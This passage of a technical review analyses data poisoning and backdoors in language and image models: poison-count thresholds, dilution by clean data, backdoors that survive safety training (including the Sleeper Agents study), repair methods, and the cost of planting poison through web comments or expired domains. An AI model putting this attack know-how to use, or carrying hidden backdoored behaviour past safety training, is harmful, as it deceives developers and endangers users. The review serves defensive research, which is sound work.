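If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on the first measure. The result for the backdoor, the behaviour most relevant to the constant count, wasn't statistically significant. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger models less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest this may be because of how Google trained these models, or because the 2-billion-parameter version was unusually vulnerable.

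Earlier evidence was also mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poison samples made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify more than twice as many texts as a 770-million-parameter model did. Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected in another of the paper's experiments, which aimed to degrade performance on other tasks.

They offer two possible reasons for the general trend. Larger models may learn more from each example, or their safety training may be easier to undo. In the formula, the first would raise a and the second would lower T. But a model that learns more from each poison sample presumably also learns more from each clean one. If a and b grow by the same factor, the formula becomes easier to interpret when written as

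P* = T/a + (b/a)·N_C

The first term shrinks and the second doesn't change, so larger models would be easier to poison with a rare trigger but no easier to corrupt on a common concept.

The runs with half and double data rule out a fixed percentage at a given model size, but model size could still cancel a weaker dependence on data. If the threshold grew with the square root of the data and fell with the square root of model size, it would be the same for every model trained according to the Chinchilla rule, say 170 documents. Halving the data would lower it to 120, and doubling it would raise the threshold to 240. All these values lie between 100, which failed, and 250, which worked.

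The training curves count against this possibility, because it implies that the backdoor should have appeared noticeably later in the runs with more data, and it didn't. The fine-tuning results are stronger evidence. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the dataset grew a hundredfold while the model stayed the same, and a rise from 50 to 90 poisoned samples would correspond to a γ of only 0.13. A change in model size can't explain such a low γ. It could still contribute to the constant count in pretraining, where Souly and colleagues say that greater size may offset a small dilution effect.

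### The missing experiment

To test the competing-data hypothesis, researchers would have to vary competing and unrelated clean data separately while keeping the model the same. For a language model, they could choose a phrase that doesn't occur in the clean data and insert it into a controlled number of clean documents, each of which continues normally. This would turn a rare trigger into a common one by degrees. For a diffusion model, they could vary the numbers of related and unrelated images. The competing theories predict different changes in the threshold:

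| Change to the clean data | Fixed share of the whole dataset | Fixed count | Competing clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add unrelated data | Rises in proportion to N | No change | No change |
| Replace unrelated data with competing data, keeping N the same | No change | No change | Rises |

The second change, replacing data, has the practical advantage of keeping the number of updates and the average number of poison samples per batch the same. Adding data normally also adds updates, which could alter the result by itself.

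The language-model version would need a third kind of clean data, which resembles the poison but lacks the trigger, because such data can make a backdoor stronger. A researcher who grouped it with the competing data might find no overall effect because the two kinds had opposite effects. Repeating the experiment with a larger model would show whether size lowers only the part of the threshold that doesn't depend on competing data.

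The main obstacle is the number of training runs. Testing four amounts of competing data, three amounts of unrelated data and five poison counts, with three random seeds for each combination, would take 180 runs. Shan and colleagues needed eight days to train a diffusion model on a million pairs. At that rate, the 180 runs would take 1,440 days on one graphics processor, or about two weeks on a hundred.

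## Dilution: what further training on fresh data does

Clean data can be mixed with the poison in a shuffled training set, as in most of the experiments described so far, or a developer can train an already poisoned model on new clean data later. The same clean samples can have little effect on an attack when mixed with the poison but eliminate it when the model trains on them afterward.

In their Llama fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues shuffled the poison into as many as 100,000 samples, and the harmless questions made almost no difference to the attack. When they instead put all the poison and the matching refusals first, followed only by harmless questions, the backdoor faded. After 100,000 clean samples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poison samples the model had seen.

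The paper equates those 100,000 samples with 32,000 updates, but at its stated batch size of 32 they would take 3,125 updates, and 32,000 updates would use about a million samples. The sample count is probably correct, since the largest dataset in these experiments had 100,000 samples.

### Why later data can erase a backdoor

In a shuffled dataset with 34 poison samples spread evenly through 100,000, the model trains on one about every 2,900 samples, or every 90 updates, and the last one typically comes shortly before training ends. When all the poison comes first, the model then trains on the whole clean dataset without another poison sample.

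Later samples can weaken the backdoor even if they don't contradict it. A model uses the same parameters for many inputs, so an update that improves its answers to cookery questions also slightly changes how it responds to the trigger. If no later sample contains the trigger, this change doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't reverse it. In a shuffled dataset, the next poison sample reverses it. A poison sample's effect on the model's output is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives to the poisoned token. If clean training lowers q from 0.95 to 0.5, the next poison sample has ten times the effect.

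A simple calculation shows how much the order could matter. Suppose each poison sample adds an amount a to the strength of the backdoor, and each clean sample removes a small share λ of whatever strength remains. After P poison samples and K clean ones, the strength is

a·P·e^(−λK) if all the poison came first, and

a·P·(1 − e^(−λK))/(λK) if it was spread evenly.

With λK = 3, the first formula leaves 5% of the original strength and the second 32%.

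But this sketch also makes a prediction that failed. For large K, the second formula is close to a·P/(λK), so an attacker would need a fixed share of the data even when the poison is spread evenly. If λK were 3 at 100,000 samples, the attack would need about three times as much poison as at 1,000. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the Llama results gives a rise from only 30 to 34. The difference could arise because the sketch gives every poison sample the same effect, whereas a poison sample has a stronger effect when the backdoor has weakened. The experiments don't show whether a fixed share would become necessary in much longer runs.

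### A poisoned image model after 200,000 clean pairs

Shan and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker stops posting poison after a successful attack and the developer keeps updating the model. They poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 100, 300 or 500 Nightshade samples, then trained it further on random pairs from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images. The attack succeeded less often as the clean data increased, but after 200,000 clean pairs, the model poisoned with 500 samples still produced the wrong content 84% of the time.

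In another of their tests, 200 poison samples gave an 87% success rate on the same model without later clean training. The 200,000 clean pairs therefore weakened the attack about as much as removing 300 of its 500 samples would have. Comparing separate tests is rough, but it suggests that the 84% figure understates the effect of the clean training, because 500 samples were well above what the attack needed.

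Most of the clean pairs had nothing to do with the poisoned concept. If related images are about 0.16% of the data for an average target concept, as in the original training data, 200,000 random pairs contain about 330 of them, fewer than the 500 poison samples. This is an estimate, not a figure from the paper. It assumes that LAION-5B has the same mix of subjects as the original training data, and the average conceals large differences between concepts. The table applies the same calculation to concepts whose frequency the researchers measured in LAION-Aesthetic:

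| Concept | Share of the dataset | Related images in 200,000 random pairs | Random pairs needed to get 500 related images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 24 | 4.2 million |
| Fantasy | 0.047% | 94 | 1.1 million |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 208 | 480,000 |
| Average target concept | 0.16% | 330 | 300,000 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 6,560 | 15,000 |

The result is therefore weak evidence that a corrupted concept can withstand training on data that contradicts it, because the update contained so little of that data. It is better evidence that a random update of this size repairs an ordinary concept slowly. The same update might repair "portrait" much more, since that concept has 20 times as many related images as the average target.

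The 2% relation for Nightshade implies that 500 poison samples can overcome 25,000 related clean images, and collecting that many related images would take about 15 million random pairs. But that relation comes from training on clean and poison data together. Clean images may weaken the poison more when the model trains on them afterward, as the harmless questions did in Llama.

However, newer data do not override older data at a fixed rate. In the competing-data sketch, an image from a model's original training counted only about 0.5% to 1% as much as one in the poisoned update. If the clean update had reduced the weight of the 500 poison samples to the same degree, they would have counted as no more than five, enough to offset about 250 related images. The clean update contained about 330 related images, which should then have been enough to defeat the attack, yet it still succeeded 84%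 of the time. One possible reason is that the original training data held far more related images than the model needed to learn the concept, so most of them added little.

It's also unclear which of the clean pairs caused the decline. The 330 related images may have caused most of it, or the other 199,670 may have gradually weakened the corrupted link, as unrelated questions did to the Llama backdoor. Researchers could find out by removing the related images from the update and repeating the test.

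### Slow and uneven decay in Pythia

Souly and colleagues measured how further pretraining on clean text affected their German backdoor. They took the Pythia checkpoint at batch 142,000, trained it on five fully poisoned batches, and then continued with clean data for the rest of the original schedule, about 995 batches or 2.1 billion tokens. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so going from 10 to 100 clean batches lowered it by about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000.

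If this pattern continued, each further reduction would require ten times as much clean training as the one before. But the test covers less than 1% of Pythia's pretraining, and a logarithmic decline can't continue indefinitely because the success rate can't fall below zero. The learning rate was also at its lowest at this point in the schedule. Lower learning rates generally change a model less per step, so further training that raised the rate again might remove the backdoor faster.

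The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to a phrase that resembled the trigger. These errors disappeared quickly during clean training, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A developer would therefore have been more likely to notice the odd behaviour by accident before the clean training than after it. Souly and colleagues point out that this gives an attacker a reason to place poison early in a run.

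In a second experiment, the researchers poisoned the halfway checkpoint with three different mixtures of clean and poison data. Once each backdoor worked almost every time, they trained the models on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps. The three backdoors faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, two backdoors could both score near that limit even if one would survive much more disturbance. That would explain why one fades sooner, but not, by itself, why their curves cross. Persistence seems to involve at least two properties, perhaps how easily the first updates disturb the behaviour and how much of it remains afterwards. With only three mixtures to compare, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which features of the poisoning make a backdoor last.

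The slower decay in Pythia doesn't show that pretraining backdoors are inherently more durable than fine-tuning ones. The Llama model went through about three times as many clean updates as the Pythia model in the first experiment, and its backdoor came from far fewer poison samples than the 5,120 in Pythia's five batches. The type of text, the behaviour and the learning rate differed too.

### Survival through post-training

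Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good responses. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two responses. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for outputs that meet a criterion, such as a command that completes a task. A backdoor planted in pretraining must survive every stage the developer uses.

Zhang and colleagues measured their four attacks after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. At 0.1% poison, every attack persisted except the one meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

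Safety training may have removed that backdoor. The researchers took the harmful requests in the poison from a public dataset and used safe responses from the same dataset in post-training. The post-training data therefore covered almost the same inputs as the poison, but it had no such close match for the gibberish attack. Alternatively, the models may never have learned the behaviour properly. They had trained on only about 5% of the data used for the full OLMo model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to answer an unsafe request coherently.

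Earlier in 2024, Hubinger and others had reported more durable backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to show two backdoored behaviours, which survived standard post-training. The behaviours lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Zhang and colleagues stress that the malicious data in that study was added in large amounts during fine-tuning, after pretraining. The study therefore showed that safety training can fail to remove a well-established backdoor, but left open whether scattered documents in a pretraining set could establish one.

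*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, follows a backdoor through a longer sequence that ends with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table gives the average attack success rate across three training runs with 0.1% of the more effective kind of poison, again requiring at least one success in 32 attempts:

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
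|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can occur naturally | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Can occur naturally | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Can occur naturally | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Absent from ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Absent from ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Absent from ordinary text | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

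The backdoors worked more often after clean fine-tuning. In the three 4-billion-parameter models with the natural trigger, the success rate ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% after pretraining and from 83.8% to 97.7% after fine-tuning, so a low score before fine-tuning did not reliably indicate a low final risk. The researchers attribute the increase to the conversation format. Until fine-tuning teaches a model the layout in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, the model rarely produces the attacker's command in the test, even if it has learned to associate that command with the trigger.

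The three stages differed in how severely they tested the backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 144,000 examples, or about 11,200 updates. Preference training took only about 220 updates at a peak learning rate 40 times lower, so it had little chance to remove the backdoor. Reinforcement learning used 200 tasks, repeated ten times, and lowered the success rate slightly in five of the six rows. Commercial developers may do far more reinforcement learning, and these results don't show how that would affect the backdoor.

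The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the final rate for a single attempt was 50.9% with the natural trigger and 1.8% with the trigger absent from ordinary text. The second backdoor survived in the sense that its rate was above that of the unpoisoned models, which never issued the command, but a single attempt would usually fail.

### What persistence depends on

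Neither the poison count nor the poison fraction is enough to predict whether an attack will last. In Llama, the same poison and the same amount of clean data produced a working backdoor when shuffled together, but almost no backdoor when the poison came first. In the agent study, 1.7-billion-parameter models with the same poison fraction and number of training tokens ended with attack success rates between 24.4% and 83.5% for the natural trigger, depending on the random seed.

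More poison may still make an attack more durable. The agent models, poisoned at a rate of 0.1%, had trained on about 500,000 poison documents, while Llama had trained on dozens or hundreds of poison samples. The agent models' backdoors survived more clean fine-tuning examples. The agent study's runs with less poison had a much lower final success rate, but their backdoors may have been weaker from the start rather than quicker to fade.

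A better test would create backdoors of similar initial strength using different poison counts and fractions, then give all the models the same clean training. The three Pythia mixtures come closest to this, but a success rate near 100% is too coarse a measure of initial strength. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities the models assign to the poisoned output, which can differ even when the backdoor works every time.

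### What a fresh-data update can tell a developer

The number of related images in an update is a more useful measure of how much it has weakened an attack on a particular concept than the update's total size. A developer can estimate that number from the captions. An update of a million random pairs would contain about 1,600 related images for the average target in the Nightshade experiments but only 120 for "alien". The developer can also prompt the model for the concept before and after the update to see whether the images have improved.

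A backdoor is harder to check, because the developer doesn't know the trigger. Good benchmark scores after an update don't show that the update removed a backdoor. In the agent study, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. If a suspected trigger fails before fine-tuning, it may still work afterward, because the backdoors in that study mostly emerged during fine-tuning.

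The updates in these experiments were also probably cleaner than a new web scrape would be, because Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had stopped uploading poison. If the attacker continues, each update can bring new poison samples along with the clean ones, and Nightshade needs only about 100. A developer who knows which concept is corrupted can avoid the wait and much of this risk by training on verified images of that concept instead of drawing more data at random.

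## Targeted repair: clean fine-tuning of a corrupted concept

In targeted repair, a developer fine-tunes the model on clean samples selected to restore a corrupted concept or suppress an unwanted behaviour. The developer must know what has gone wrong and have examples that the attacker hasn't tampered with. Random data is an inefficient substitute because so little of it relates to any one concept.

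### Finding out what is corrupted

Users usually notice when an everyday concept is corrupted, since anyone who asks for a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake, but a backdoor stays hidden because ordinary users have no reason to enter its trigger.

A complaint can be hard to trace to the poisoned concept because the damage spreads to related concepts. Shan and colleagues found that poisoning "fantasy art" also changed the results for "a painting by Michael Whelan", a fantasy illustrator whose name is not close to that phrase in the model's text representation. A developer who received complaints about Whelan might collect clean pictures of his work and leave "fantasy art" corrupted.

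Some wrong images also look harmless to most people. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, made a model respond to ordinary prompts with hateful memes, which fringe communities use to attack particular groups. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker does not flag one of these memes, Pepe the Frog. Another classifier was over 90% accurate on unsafe images in general but only 44% accurate on hateful memes. An attacker can also choose a prompt that the targeted group is especially likely to use, so the developer may depend on reports from that group.

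A developer may know neither a backdoor's trigger nor the behaviour it causes. Souly and colleagues mention methods that try to reconstruct triggers, for instance by looking for suspicious neurons and generating inputs that activate them. A developer who can guess the behaviour can instead train against it directly.

### One clean image among the poison

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues studied how to hide an attack, but their results also provide evidence about repair. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 20 memes captioned "a photo of a cat". The model then produced the meme when prompted for cats, and also when prompted for dogs, airplanes and trucks. An attacker would want to avoid this spread, because a company testing the model before using it would probably notice.

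The researchers therefore started again from the clean model and added one ordinary photograph of a dog, correctly captioned, to the 20 poison samples. The table gives the results for an antisemitic caricature, the meme that caused the most general damage. The FID comes from 2,000 varied prompts, and lower values are better.

| Training data | FID | Result for "cat" | Result for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
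| No fine-tuning | 40.4 | Cats | Dogs |
| 20 poison samples | 91.9 | Caricature | Caricature |
| 20 poison samples and 1 dog photograph | 49.4 | Caricature | Dogs |

Prompts for airplanes and trucks also produced normal images again. The dog photograph weakened the attack on "cat" only slightly. The average similarity between the generated images and the caricature fell by about 11% for dog prompts and 5% for cat prompts.

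One image had such a large effect partly because the model trained on it 40 times, as it did on each poison sample. The damage to "dog" was also indirect. No poison caption mentioned dogs, so no poison sample directly contradicted the clean photograph, which only had to teach the model to treat dogs and cats differently. The choice of image also mattered. After training on ten pictures of cartoon cars instead, the model still produced the caricature for both cat and dog prompts.

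A developer could make the same change by accident. If users complained about dogs, the developer might fine-tune the model on clean pictures of dogs. The model might then generate dogs correctly again, and its FID might look almost normal, while "cat" remained corrupted. That would make the attack harder to find. This is an inference, because Wu and colleagues mixed the clean image with the poison, whereas a developer would train on clean images afterwards.

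They did test one kind of later training, fine-tuning a poisoned model on ten pictures of a red racing car captioned "a photo of a cartoon automobile". The model learned to draw the car, but its images for "cat" were still over 75% similar to the caricature, close to the 77% they had counted as a successful attack in another test. The ten unrelated images therefore repaired very little, but they were enough to change what the model drew for a familiar phrase, so ten or 20 clean pictures of cats might have changed "cat" just as easily. Wu and colleagues recommend that the owner of an image service collect user reports and fine-tune the model on clean images for the affected prompts, but they didn't test this kind of repair.

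### Suppressing a backdoor without its trigger

Souly and colleagues tested a repair that requires knowing the backdoor's behaviour but not its trigger. Their backdoor made models switch from English to German, so they prepared 2,000 German questions with English answers for a procedure they call simulated alignment. German stands in for harmful output, and the examples train the model to avoid it even when the user's question invites it. They don't describe adding the trigger to any of these examples.

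The experiment started with two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, one fine-tuned on 90 poisoned samples and the other on 180, each in a dataset of 10,000. Further fine-tuning on 50 to 100 corrective examples sharply reduced the attack success rate. With at least 100, the rate was below 30%, but the backdoor did not disappear completely. Each update used one example, so the repair took only about 100 updates.

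For Pythia, whose backdoor came from continued pretraining, the researchers used all 2,000 examples in 250 updates. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not they had first fine-tuned the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

The German questions may explain why so few examples were enough. The datasets that created the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo contained more than 9,800 English questions with English answers, and these didn't prevent it. A model that already answers English questions in English learns little about language choice from another such example. A German question makes a German answer more likely, so training on an English answer changes the model more.

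But the corrective examples also came after the poison, and later training can weaken a backdoor whatever the new data contains, as it did in Llama even in runs of only 1,000 samples. Training another copy of the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 English questions with English answers could have separated the effect of the corrective content from that of further training.

This backdoor may also have been unusually easy to suppress. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely uses a method that changes relatively few of the model's parameters, which would have confined the backdoor to those parameters. They also note that earlier work found supervised fine-tuning most effective against backdoors in smaller models.

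Unlike the researchers, a developer often won't know which behaviour to suppress. Ordinary safety training already covers compliance with harmful requests, which is one likely target. A developer has less reason to train against an unexpected change of language or a preference for a particular company.

### How many clean images would be enough?

In GPT-3.5-turbo, about one corrective example per poison sample, or fewer, removed most of the backdoor's effect. This fits the idea that a few hundred clean samples should be able to restore a concept that a few hundred poison samples corrupted. But the poison in that case consisted of ordinary questions with translated answers. Nightshade samples are optimised to have more influence than ordinary images, so repairing their damage may take more than one clean image per poison sample.

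Under the 2% relation, one Nightshade sample offsets about 50 related clean images, so undoing 100 samples would take about 5,000 clean images. Nobody has tested this inference, and 5,000 may be too few, because the 2% relation describes the point at which an attack still succeeds 90% of the time. The earlier formula for the probability of the poisoned outcome counts each Nightshade sample as 450 clean images. By that formula, reducing the success rate to 50% would take 45,000 clean images, and reducing it to 10% would take 405,000.

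These estimates assume the model trains on the clean and poisoned images together. In a repair, the clean images come last, when samples can have far more influence. Shan and colleagues needed only 1,000 mismatched pairs to override concepts that existing models had learned from an average of 986,000 clean images. Those pairs were ordinary pictures with the wrong captions, so ordinary pictures with the right captions should have a similar effect when they come last. If so, about 1,000 clean images would repair a concept. A repair would need many more only if the link left by 100 Nightshade samples were harder to replace than one learned from nearly a million clean images.

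| Basis for the estimate | Clean images needed to undo 100 Nightshade samples |
|---|---|
| One clean sample per poison sample, as in GPT-3.5-turbo | about 100 |
| Mismatched pairs that overrode concepts in existing models | 750 to 1,000 |
| 2% relation, reducing success to 90% | 5,000 |
| Weighted formula, reducing success to 10% | 405,000 |

The estimate of about 1,000 is the most plausible because it comes from image models and from samples added late in training. It also fits the finding that 200,000 random pairs did not repair Stable Diffusion 2. Those pairs probably included about 330 related images, and even 500 mismatched pairs had only a weak effect on SDXL. The comparison is still indirect. Researchers could test the estimate directly with fairly little compute by poisoning an existing model with 100 Nightshade samples, then fine-tuning separate copies on 100, 300, 1,000 and 5,000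 verified images of the concept.

A developer could also copy Nightshade's consistency when choosing clean images, leaving out the alterations that hide the poison. Typical pictures of dogs with short, plain captions might repair "dog" faster than a varied collection would, but the repaired model might then draw dogs with less variety.

For common concepts, finding enough images is easier than making sure they are clean. The word "dog" appears in about 600,000 captions in LAION-Aesthetic, so a repair set of 5,000 images would need less than 1% of the images available. But in a test by Shan and colleagues, a filter that checks whether images match their captions found only 47% of the Nightshade samples and wrongly flagged 10% of clean images. Under the 2% relation, about 100 Nightshade samples would make a repair set of 5,000 images useless. Images collected before the attack, or taken by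 photographers the developer trusts, would be safer than images from a new web search. For a rare concept, such as a little-known artist's style, fewer than 1,000 images may exist.

### Costs and relapse

Suppressing a behaviour can also remove legitimate uses of it. The simulated alignment examples teach a model to answer German questions in English, which would be a serious fault in a product with German users. The problem is smaller when the unwanted behaviour is nearly always harmful. But an AI agent has to run commands to be useful, so a developer couldn't train it to avoid all commands. The training examples would have to distinguish legitimate commands from the attacker's.

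Souly and colleagues don't report how the corrective examples affected other abilities. Another of their tests indicates how much damage a small fine-tuning set can do. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 samples without any poison and tested it on 100 questions from each of several benchmarks:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on 1,000 unpoisoned samples |
|---|---|---|
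| Easier science questions, correct answers | 95% | 50% |
| Harder science questions, correct answers | 84% | 41% |
| Everyday physical reasoning, correct answers | 76% | 58% |
| Harmless questions that look harmful, refusals | 6% | 29% |

The researchers attribute part of the decline to the answer format, because the training data had no multiple-choice questions and the model often failed to answer with a letter. They suspect that better-chosen harmless data would prevent the loss. A developer could therefore mix varied ordinary samples into a repair set. This probably wouldn't weaken the repair much, since unrelated samples in a shuffled dataset have little effect on what a model learns from the rest.

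Image models have a similar problem, because changes to one concept spread to related concepts. Fine-tuning only on dogs could make a model's pictures of wolves look more like dogs. Adding some clean pictures of wolves and cats should help, since a single picture of a dog was enough to separate "dog" from a corrupted "cat". People should also examine the results, because automatic classifiers label some malformed images as correct.

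A weakened backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If the trigger works a quarter of the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts have about a 76% chance of at least one success. The backdoor might also recover during further training, which Souly and colleagues don't report for the repaired models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a low success rate at one stage of training didn't rule out a high one later, so recovery is plausible. A developer who knows the trigger should test it again after every later stage.

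A repaired image concept could also become corrupted again if the next update includes more of the attacker's images.

### Returning to an earlier version

Shan and colleagues write that poisoned models have "few alternatives beyond regressing to an older model version". They argue that machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training samples, is impractical for large generative models. But unlearning requires the developer to identify the poison samples, whereas targeted repair requires only knowing which concept is corrupted and having clean examples of it. The researchers tested later training on random images, but not on images chosen for the poisoned concept. Their statement is therefore a judgement about the available methods, and it counts against that judgement that 1,000 ordinary pairs easily replaced an established concept.

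Returning to an earlier version does, however, remove everything the model learned from the poisoned update, including corrupted concepts and backdoors that nobody has found. The developer only needs to know when the poison arrived. Targeted repair becomes less attractive as the number of corrupted concepts grows. At 1,000 clean images per concept, repairing 250 concepts would take 250,000 images, more than the 100,000 pairs used for the entire update in the Nightshade experiments.

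The option is much less useful for a model trained from scratch on shuffled data, because the poison is spread through the whole run. A checkpoint trained on almost no poison has also been trained on very little clean data, so the developer would practically have to start again.

Even if a developer can revert to a clean earlier version, doing so loses the benefits of the update, and repeating the update with the same data would repeat the attack. A developer who knows which concept was corrupted could first remove every new pair whose caption mentions that concept or a closely related one. Nightshade's captions name the concept they attack, so this should remove the poison without anyone having to identify the poisoned images. For an average target in the Nightshade experiments, it would discard only about 160 clean pairs out of 100,000, and the model would keep what it had learned about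 the concept from its original training.

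## What growing datasets mean for attackers and defenders

Removing every pair that mentions a corrupted concept is practical in an update of 100,000 pairs, but developers also have to protect training sets that are thousands of times larger. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks get easier as these datasets grow, because the number of poison samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant while the data come from more places where someone can plant material.

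The conclusion also requires the planted behaviour to survive realistic post-training, which Souly and colleagues didn't test.

### The poison needed in a dataset ten times larger

Suppose 250 poison samples are just enough for an attack to succeed on a dataset of 100 million samples. If the attack targets a concept and needs poison equal to 2% of the clean samples related to it, there are 12,500 such samples. The table shows how much poison the attack needs after the dataset grows to 1 billion samples.

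| What the attack requires | Poison needed before | Poison needed after | Share of the larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of the whole dataset | 250 | 2,500 | 0.00025% |
| A fixed concept ratio, for a concept that keeps its share of the data | 250 | 2,500 | 0.00025% |
| A fixed concept ratio, for a concept that gains no new samples | 250 | 250 | 0.000025% |
| A fixed count | 250 | 250 | 0.000025% |

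Backdoors with rare triggers need a fixed number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size, at least for the simple behaviours and dataset sizes that researchers have tested. Attacks on a model's overall quality depend on the poisoned share of the whole dataset, so a larger dataset helps the developer because attackers must corrupt more examples.

Almost any larger web crawl would add clean images of dogs, but it might add none by an illustrator who stopped publishing years ago. So as datasets grow, attackers have more reason to target subjects that few people photograph or write about. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, raise a similar concern about languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily supply a large part of the training data.

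### Uploads and the chance of inclusion

An attacker who posts poison on the open web doesn't control how much of it enters a training set. If each sample has a probability p of inclusion, getting P* samples into the data takes about

U = P*/p

uploads. Suppose p was 1% before the dataset grew, so that 250 poison samples took 25,000 uploads. The number of uploads needed after tenfold growth depends on what has happened to p:

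| Poison needed after growth | p rises to 10% | p stays at 1% | p falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (the attack needs a fixed share) | 25,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| 250 (the attack needs a fixed count) | 2,500 | 25,000 | 50,000 |

A developer who collects ten times as much of the same web also picks up ten times as many of the attacker's samples. An attack that needs a fixed share of the training data therefore takes no more uploads than before, and one that needs a fixed number of poisoned samples takes only a tenth as many. The argument of Souly and colleagues is strongest when datasets grow this way.

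If the web has grown tenfold and the developer still collects the same share of it, p doesn't change. The attacker has more sites to choose from, which may make posting easier, but a fixed-count attack still needs the same number of uploads. Stricter selection lowers p and can make the attack harder even though the threshold stays the same.

Datasets can also grow without adding material from new outsiders. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, lists scientific papers and public-domain books among its sources, and an anonymous attacker can't easily add to either. Developers can license archives, train on the same documents several times, or have a model rewrite existing text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison meant to cause gibberish or make a model repeat its instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about products or facts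 survived.

### From a web comment to a trained model

Graf and colleagues estimated p for comments on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. To avoid tampering with real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with short questions and answers. They then applied Dolma 3's filters.

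| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Of the pages whose comments reached the extracted text, 5.5% passed the filters when they contained planted comments, compared with 7.2% when they contained the original ones. The filters apply to whole documents, so whether a short comment passes depends largely on the article above it.

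If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would need to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider that many attempts feasible with automated posting.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Most of the sampled pages have no comments, and an attacker would skip those. For pages with comments, p is about 4%, which reduces the number of attempts to about 6,300. But an attacker could need more attempts than estimated, because the sample includes only pages that Common Crawl had already collected, some sites block automated posting, and other developers may filter more strictly.

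The estimate also combines a threshold for one kind of poison with a survival rate for another. The 250 documents that made models output gibberish averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. A developer who rewrites web text would also remove gibberish more reliably than an ordinary-looking claim. The estimate therefore doesn't show that 250 comments would install a backdoor.

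Graf and colleagues tested such text by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison had no trigger and favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the poisoned models preferred the favoured company than clean models of the same size did.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning |
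|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The researchers used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% came to roughly 26,000 poison tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. At that fixed rate, the effect before fine-tuning was greater with larger datasets, but those datasets were also used to train larger models.

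Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. However, the agent backdoors that grew stronger during fine-tuning had the highest success rates in the largest model. Larger models therefore don't consistently preserve poison better, and an attacker who gets enough samples into the data may still fail.

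### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied two ways to poison a dataset that depend less on luck. One affects image datasets that contain only captions and web addresses, so each developer downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name has expired, someone can buy it and supply different images from the old addresses, while the captions in the dataset stay the same.

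The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. They also calculated the minimum share an attacker could control for $1,000. Multiplying that share by the size of the dataset gives the number of images:

| Dataset | Year | Images | Share available for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 0.32% | about 190 |
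| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
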